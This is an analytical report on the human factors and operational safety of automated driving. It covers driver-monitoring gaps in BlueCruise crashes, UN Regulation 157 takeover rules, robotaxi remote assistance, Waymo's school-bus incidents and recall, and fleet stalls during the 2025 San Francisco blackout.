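Takeover experiments normally begin with an alarm or an obvious event, but the harder task at Level 2 is to keep watching while nothing happens. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB reviews decades of research from several industries which found that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. They tend to check a reliable system less and less, which is called automation complacency. The safety operator in Tempe also looked away from the road, despite being employed to watch it.

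Drivers can become complacent by learning sensibly from experience. A driver whose car has completed 1,000 trips without a failure has good reason to trust it, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 330 trips (at 95% confidence). A driver's personal experience therefore cannot show that failures are rare enough to ignore.

On-road studies, which measure attention rather than takeover time, confirm that drivers change their behaviour. According to the NTSB's review, Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025) found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found longer glances away from the road. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers whose system required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.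 Some of the difference may arise because people switch the system on when they want to use a phone.

Better automation can make drivers more distracted. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activity with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer, because the later system steered for longer without interruption.

Trust also affects drivers who are looking at the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that some drivers saw a hazard and still did not act, because they expected the car to respond. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes and found that the share comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. Instructions seem to have little effect on this trust. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of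 its Level 2 investigations.

### How cars monitor the driver

Older driver monitoring systems measure the turning force a driver applies to the steering wheel. This shows whether a hand is on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the car had been steering itself for 37 minutes and had detected a hand on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

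Newer systems use a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointed. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that permits hands-free driving on certain mapped highways, gives a first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At 75 mph, the car travels about 168 metres in that time. If the driver does not look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a physical alert, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

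The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver can shift their eyes that quickly but can hardly recognise a stopped car at night.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

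The car had given the driver no warning of the Honda. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was concerned about false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but detected no hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of these systems to react with enough confidence in such conditions.

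The monitoring camera recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Direction | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver was probably following navigation directions to a charging station. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because each look at the road restarted the timer. It alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The alerts may have brought his eyes back to the road each time, but he looked away again.

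Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, uses a stricter test. For a top rating, a car has to detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only if the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver exceeded the 10 seconds, so a system built to this rule would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds before the final recording.

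The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The camera recorded the Ford driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

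NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a test driver to look directly at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded the test driver as looking at the windshield, because the phone and the road are in almost the same direction from the camera's position. She could therefore have used the phone without triggering an alert.

In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had just avoided the stopped vehicles, so an attentive driver had a chance to respond. In San Antonio, the car ahead changed lanes quickly. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers, which shows that a driver can react quickly and still crash.

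In its final report, dated 31 March 2026, the NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It lists the failure of the car's systems to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction and overreliance. It also criticises Ford for allowing such a high speed. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of complacency, because an impaired driver might have missed the cars even without automation.

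The NTSB asked Ford to make new cars detect repeated short glances and tell when a driver is looking at a phone rather than the road, and asked NHTSA to require similar abilities in all new Level 2 cars. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The NTSB also credited Ford with combining a camera with steering sensors and with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads, measures that improve on older designs but did not prevent these crashes.

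### The Fairfield crash

Detecting a sleeping driver is a more basic test of driver monitoring. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through cones and flares and hit a patrol car. Its driver reportedly said he was asleep. When Digital Trends described the case, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about how well FSD detects closures or monitors drivers.

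Whatever the outcome in Fairfield, Tesla's driver monitoring has known gaps. According to the owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, a witness in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep while travelling at about 100 km/h. A monitoring system could warn the driver and slow the car when it cannot detect the driver's eyes.

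### The case for supervised automation

A Level 2 system can reduce crashes even if its driver is less attentive than a manual driver, because both have to fail before the car hits something. Let m be the chance that a manual driver fails to respond to a hazard in time, s the chance that the system misses it, and f the chance that the supervising driver then fails too. Supervised automation is safer when

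s × f < m

Suppose a manual driver fails at one in 1,000 hazards and the system at one in 100. The system with a supervising driver is then safer than manual driving if the supervisor catches more than nine in ten of the system's misses. A driver who occasionally glances at a phone might manage that.

But the answer depends on the hazard. For a car ahead that slows in daylight, s may be very small. For a stationary car at night on a fast road, BlueCruise's s was close to 1, so a driver using it had to be as attentive as a manual driver to be equally safe. An upgrade that makes the system more reliable can also increase the risk. If it halves s but drivers relax so much that f triples, the combined failure rate rises by half. The formula leaves out crashes that the system itself causes, for example by braking for no reason.

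The main data in favour of driver supervision come from Tesla, which reports that its fleet travels more than twice as many miles between major collisions with FSD engaged as when people drive its cars manually. Drivers choose when to use FSD, which weakens that comparison, but it would be surprising if supervision were as ineffective as the worst crashes suggest.

The US crash database cannot settle the question because it counts incidents without the miles driven, so it gives no crash rate. Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the Level 2 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2025, or about 85%, while most other manufacturers reported fewer than 32 each. Much of that gap may exist because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and the NTSB considers such crashes likely to be underreported.

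A fair test would compare the same drivers, cars and roads with automated steering on and off, and with emergency braking active throughout. Emergency braking does not need automated steering, so its benefits should not count in favour of Level 2. For now, the evidence supports keeping the driver involved more than it supports abandoning the technology. One way to keep the driver involved is shared steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without switching the system off. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that it keeps drivers more engaged, although the car holds its lane less precisely and the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

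### Takeover rules in UN Regulation 157

Rules for Level 3 have to allow for a driver who is not watching at all. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Separate UN rules cover driver control assistance systems and treat them as Level 2.

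When a Regulation 157 system can no longer continue, it has to issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The sequence is as follows:

- At the start, the car's own screens stop showing films or other entertainment, and the system keeps driving.
- Within 4 seconds, the request has to become more insistent.
- If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the start. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops.
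- After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, about 524 metres in all. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the system has to make its request early enough to stop before that point, which it can do with a map.

The ten-second handover sequence is too slow for a sudden hazard, because a sensor that detects a stopped car at 150 metres gives only about four seconds' notice at that speed. The regulation therefore requires the system to make its own emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary. The driver is the fallback for conditions that the system cannot handle for long, such as missing lane markings, and the system remains responsible for avoiding obstacles until the driver takes over.

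The same division explains why the rules allow for drivers who are slow to take over. In the log-normal illustration, one driver in 600 takes more than ten seconds. Under Regulation 157, that driver's car begins to stop, whereas a Level 2 car that has missed a hazard hits it. Stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers, so cars that can safely change lanes may look for a better place to stop.

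The system also has to check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after meeting the test could therefore count as available for up to 30 seconds. The car then has to warn the driver and, if the driver doesn't respond, issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. The minimum risk manoeuvre might not start for another 10 seconds, so the car might travel for 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at top speed, with nobody able to take over. A camera that recognises closed eyes could shorten that time considerably.

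Those 55 seconds are safe only if the ADS detects everything it needs to. If the ADS misses a broken-down car or a person walking away from one, it issues no transition demand, and a driver who is watching a film is unlikely to notice the hazard.

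## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless taxi has to get human help over a mobile network. A person in a remote centre can look through the car's cameras and answer a question that the software cannot settle. Normally, the car first sends a request for help.

### Advice, remote driving and fleet monitoring

A remote assistant only advises the ADS, while a remote driver steers and brakes the car over the network. Fleet monitoring staff track the location, battery charge and faults of many cars. They may send a repair crew or close an area to all of those cars without advising any single one.

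Network delay does much more harm in remote driving than in remote assistance. If a remote driver sees the road half a second late, the car has already travelled another 2.2 metres at 10 mph, or 6.7 metres at 30 mph. The same delay is usually acceptable when a remote assistant tells a stationary car that a lorry is parked.

Remote assistance can include driving the car. Tesla's remote assistance staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which collects answers from seven companies. Waymo says its agents never steer or drive the car, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's Event Response Team, a US group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses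 Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* gives the speed as 2 mph.

Waymo also says its staff do not passively watch live video. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, so they could not watch much of it. A remote agent is therefore not a substitute for a safety driver, who watches the road for a single vehicle.

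### One request, from trigger to reply

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a stationary delivery van on a two-lane street. The software estimates a 50% chance that the van is parked rather than waiting to move. Overtaking would mean crossing the centre line, so the car stops and sends a request for help to a remote human.

The request contains recent camera images and might also include the car's position on the map, the objects it has detected and its proposed path. The agent sees a question such as "Is this vehicle parked?" with a short list of answers, notices the driver unloading boxes and selects "yes". The planner can now evaluate overtaking, but the ADS still has to check for oncoming traffic and for pedestrians who step out from behind the van.

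The car does not have to wait for the reply. Waymo says the ADS resolves most of its requests before a human responds, for example when the van drives away. The exchanges "typically last only seconds", according to a Waymo letter quoted in Techyes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026).

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This claim is easiest to believe when the danger is an object, such as a cyclist whom lidar detects on a path the agent has approved, because the ADS can keep the vehicle stopped. The claim is harder to believe when the question is about what a scene means, since the vehicle requested help only because its own estimate was uncertain.

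Even an uncertain estimate from the software is useful for checking the agent's reply. The software could combine the two with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier lane-closure example. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) that a bus ahead has its stop signals on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A reply of "no" is then 49 times less likely if the signals are on than if they are off. It lowers the odds to 9 to 49 and the probability to about 16%, which is still far too high for a car to drive past children. If the software had started at 50%, the same reply would have lowered the probability to 2%. A planner that replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer would proceed in both cases.

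### Too late for a missed pedestrian

Remote assistance works well for the van because the car can stop before requesting help. If the detector misses a pedestrian without registering a problem, nothing triggers a request.

A request would not help much even if the car sent it immediately. If the video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the agent, the agent responds in 2.7 seconds (the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined) and the reply takes another 0.15 seconds, the car starts to brake after three seconds. At 30 mph, it travels 40 metres in that time, about twice the distance it needs to stop when it reacts by itself. The agent would probably be slower than the drivers in those studies, because they were already sitting in the car when the alarm sounded.

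Remote help is therefore a fallback for confusion, and it depends on the car recognising the confusion and waiting safely.

### Recall 25E084: cars that moved off for the bus

School buses in the United States show flashing red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and remain stopped. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA (2025), the car passed the bus's crossing control arm near students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October.

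According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Moving on is sensible when the car is in the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS could classify a car that was yielding to a stopped school bus as impeding it, and the car then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

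The car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it, so better detection would not have fixed this fault. The filing does not mention a remote agent. The older feature caused this behaviour only after the new prediction method changed its inputs, so testing either component alone might not have revealed the problem.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix, which stopped the cars from prioritising moving out of the way, reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations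 related to the fault and no collisions.

This account may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents there since May. Any that happened before the August release need another explanation.

Austin's school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in the first months of the school year. In one, the car passed "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In an NHTSA email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether it would comply.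 Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). Safety engineer Phil Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). To settle this, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Koopman also points out that, short of suspending service, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or routed the cars away from buses, whose positions are available in online tracking software.

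### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

Eight weeks after the last car received the update, another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin, and this time a remote agent was involved. The NTSB published an account in March 2026 and still marked it as preliminary in September. It has not determined a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. A Waymo car with nobody on board, travelling the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

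The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The agent's wrong answer was a human error, but the software acted on it despite having enough evidence of a stopped school bus to halt the car and query the agent. The NTSB does not report the software's confidence, what images the agent saw or whether the ADS compared the reply with its own detections. The fault behind the recall is also absent from the NTSB's account, since the car stayed still until the agent replied.

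Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor outdated video is likely to explain the agent's reply, though Markey raises both possibilities in his report. Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. The typical delay from a US centre is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its signals on before and after the reply. A connection fault could have caused a much longer delay, but the NTSB does not mention one.

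The passing traffic may better explain the agent's answer. Four drivers had passed the bus before the agent answered, and someone who saw cars moving freely could easily infer that the signals were off. This is conjecture until the NTSB publishes the images or interviews.

### NHTSA's query into the remedy

Incidents continued after the December recall. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation. One of them, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

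On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but this is not necessarily as bad as it sounds. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo completed the fix, so if NHTSA's count runs well into 2026, most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate dropped. Outsiders cannot check because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came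 After the Software Fix* (2026). Still, Waymo presented the update as the fix for this behaviour, and its cars kept passing school buses afterwards.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. It also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. At least six months without a citation is encouraging, although schools close for much of the summer. A citation also requires someone to record the offence. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing the offences. Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation.

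NHTSA has not published how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. The remedy depends on this, because an update that keeps cars stopped for a bus would not correct an agent's wrong answer, and retraining agents would not help if the car never sent a request. For each incident, investigators need to know whether the car sent a request, what the request was, what the agent saw and which software version acted on the reply.

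### What seven companies told the Senate

Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 and published the results of his investigation on 31 March. His office's report argues for federal regulation, but its figures come from the companies.

Every company refused to say how often its vehicles need help. Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on the rate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride. If an average request took 20 seconds, these figures would be consistent with anything from one request per hundred rides to five requests per ride.

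Markey argues that frequent requests for help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting. Asking for advice does not make a car less automated under SAE International's definitions, but the frequency of requests matters a great deal for safety. If agents wrongly clear a car to proceed once in 10,000 replies, that error happens about five times a year in a fleet that needs 1,000 replies a week, and 100 times a week in a fleet that needs a million.

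Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents need a local driving licence but not a US one. At Motional, a few agents have no US licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local US road rules and checks every agent's driving history, colour vision and spatial recognition. A licence test covers few of the skills a remote agent needs, so a company's results on realistic prompts would be better evidence of its agents' competence than their licences.

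The companies also reported the delay in one direction between vehicle and agent:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

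The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's overseas centres add about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, which is little compared with an exchange of several seconds. Delay becomes important if the scene can change before the answer arrives. For example, an agent might correctly report that a bus has no signals on, but the bus driver might switch them on while the reply is in transit. The ADS should therefore discard a reply when the scene has changed. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that "conflicts with reality".

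### Questions, views and workload

The Austin prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any signals. To remove the ambiguity, the software could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether any red light is flashing, and whether a stop arm is out. A "cannot tell" button would let the agent keep the car stationary instead of guessing. The software could also ask the agent to mark the folded stop arm in the image before the car moves, which is harder to do by reflex.

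A remote agent can answer even a well-worded question incorrectly if the view is too narrow. The Waymo car had approached the bus and might have recorded it slowing down, but an agent who joins after the car has stopped sees only what the request includes. A short or choppy clip can show a strobing light only while it is dark, and a passing car can hide the stop arm. Sending the previous ten seconds, with a wide view and a close-up, would give the agent some of the context that a driver on the street has, but it would take longer to watch.

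An agent's expectations also affect the answer. In laboratory searches modelled on baggage screening, people miss a target more often when it is rare. If nearly every bus prompt is about a parked bus with its signals off, an agent may learn to answer "no" quickly and be right almost every time. This habit resembles automation complacency in drivers, and telling agents to be careful is unlikely to remove it.

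A heavy workload makes hurried answers more likely. An agent may deal with a blocked lane in Phoenix and then a school bus in Austin, with a few seconds to understand each scene. Companies can reserve time for high-risk prompts or send them to specialists, but both require spare staff. Requests can still pile up when an outage stops many cars at once.

For a few kinds of question, such as whether a school bus's signals are off, a second agent's confirmation is probably worth the delay. A second agent adds little if the same video misleads both, so the second agent should see video from another camera or a later clip, and should not see the first agent's answer. The car should move only if both agents report that the signals are off. The delay is usually short because a school bus seldom stays for long.

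A company can measure its agents' errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. If the agents answer 3,000 test prompts about active buses without a mistake, their true error rate on such prompts is probably below one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). The test prompts would have to include difficult views, such as a bus with other cars passing it. Markey's report gives no error rate for any company's agents.

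## Loss of power, networks and remote services

Remote assistants can help a car only if its request reaches them and one of them is free to answer. A power cut or network fault can cut off a whole fleet from that help at once, often just as the streets become harder to drive.

### What still works on board

A driverless car carries its own sensors, computers and battery, so it can keep driving for some time without any outside service. The table lists six services a car may use.

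| Service lost | What still works | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | Detection, planning, braking and the stored map | Finish the trip or park, and discard messages that arrive too late |
| Satellite positioning | Matching lidar to the stored map; wheel and inertial sensors | Continue while the match is good, and otherwise slow down and park |
| Traffic signals | Detection of the junction, other traffic and police officers | Treat the junction as a four-way stop, or obey the officer |
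| Map and closure feeds | The last downloaded map; detection of cones and signs | Trust the map less and avoid roads where closures are likely |
| Dispatch | The current trip | Complete it, accept no new one and go to a stored parking place |
| Remote assistance | Every decision the car can make alone | Take a cautious legal option, or leave the traffic lane before waiting |

Some of these substitutes work only for a short time. If wheel and inertial sensors accumulate an error of 1% of the distance travelled, the car's estimated position is off by 5 metres after 500 metres, more than the width of a lane. Matching lidar to the map corrects the error, but a long bridge may have few features to match.

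A car that receives no reply from remote assistance also needs a way to detect whether the agents are busy or the request never arrived. If a computer at the remote centre acknowledges each request within a second or so, a car that gets no acknowledgement can stop waiting and act without assistance.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several things that a safety plan treats as separate. The chance that a car meets a hard scene and has no help is

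P(hard scene and no help) = P(hard scene) × P(no help | hard scene)

Suppose a car meets a scene it cannot handle alone in 1 of every 1,000 minutes, and remote help is unavailable equally often. If these events were independent, both would happen in the same minute once per million minutes. But suppose blackouts take up 1 minute in 5,000, or just under two hours a year, and in a quarter of those minutes the car meets such a scene and has no remote help. Blackouts alone then produce 50 such minutes per million, even though remote help is still available 99.9% of the time.

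A blackout turns off traffic lights and street lamps and can shut down the operator's depots. Mobile phone masts often have only a few hours of battery power, so a long blackout can also cut off the mobile network. Large festivals congest both the streets and the mobile network. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a problem that stops one is likely to stop others nearby.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

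On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's total. Waymo operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) says 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

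The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, answered on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines the two filings with the utility's times, which Smart Cities Dive reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark traffic signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's start time for the main outage |
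| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Outage peaks; Waymo's own facilities lose power and it starts recalling cars |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew's route |
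| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of incidents to the city reach their highest level |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days later. The company says a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars stopped at junctions. The spike began at about sunset. Darkness may have made the junctions harder to assess, although Waymo has not said so.

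The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. At least 63 ended with someone retrieving the car, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The authority also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

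The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff say they recorded only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work. Waymo is aware of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city is aware of at least four.

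Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., on a day when they received about 40% more calls than usual. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The firefighters' encounter at 2:20 p.m. does not disprove this, since a few early cases are consistent with a backlog that began at 5 p.m. But that encounter and the dispatchers' calls, which began at 3 p.m., were warnings. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, Waymo had also failed to respond effectively to the city's calls, and it acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

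Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told the March hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Those reasons support finishing trips already under way more strongly than they support accepting new ones.

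### Request overload and the claim of a lost network

In the first days, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote agents. Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, also raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but labelled it speculation. Smith's alternative explanations were that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests when too many arrived.

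Waymo has consistently blamed the number of requests. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company repeated this explanation at a CPUC conference on 9 January but withheld the number of stopped cars as a trade secret. Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later.

A surge of requests could reach Waymo only if many cars were still connected, so a complete loss of the network is unlikely, though local gaps remain possible. The worst delays began about four hours after the main outage, roughly when some masts could have run out of battery power. To rule out local gaps, Waymo would have to publish when each car sent its request, when the request arrived and when an agent answered.

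### How a backlog stops a fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars has 12 remote assistants, who take 30 seconds to handle each request. If each car averages one request an hour, the requests take 30,000 seconds of staff time an hour, which keeps about eight assistants busy, and a car rarely has to wait. The 12 assistants can handle 1,440 requests an hour, so a 44% increase in requests would use up their spare capacity.

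In a blackout, each car might send ten requests per hour of driving, or one every six minutes. If every car kept moving, that would make 10,000 requests an hour. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the rate falls until it matches the 24 requests a minute that the assistants can answer:

1,000 / (6 + W) = 24

Here W is the average response time in minutes, including the assistant's 30 seconds of work. It is about 36 minutes. About 856 cars are stopped at any moment, and the first 500 stop within just over five minutes. The table shows the effect of different remedies once the backlog has settled.

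| Change | Average response | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 min | 856 |
| Twice as many assistants | 15 min | 712 |
| Half as many cars | 15 min | 356 |
| Two requests per car-hour instead of ten | 12 min | 280 |
| One request per car-hour | About 30 s | 8 |

Doubling the staff and halving the fleet shorten the wait equally, but halving the fleet also halves the number of cars left in the road. Reducing the number of requests helps most and does not require the operator to find trained people at short notice.

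Waymo's case does not fit this model neatly. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within two hours and each had needed a 30-second answer, 29 of the company's roughly 70 assistants could have kept up. Requests may have taken much longer at crowded junctions, cars may have sent several requests per junction, or fewer assistants may have been available because they also serve other cities. Poor sorting of requests, as Smith suggested, would have made any of these problems worse. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long they took, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra staff would have helped.

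### Wuhan in 2026 and Cruise in 2023

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of an elevated road, with lorries passing fast on both sides. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong report, his calls for help from the car were cut off automatically. The car then drove itself to the side of the road, and police and a company driver got him out about an hour later. Since the car eventually pulled over by itself, it may have been able to do so at the start, unless the original fault had also disabled its driving functions.

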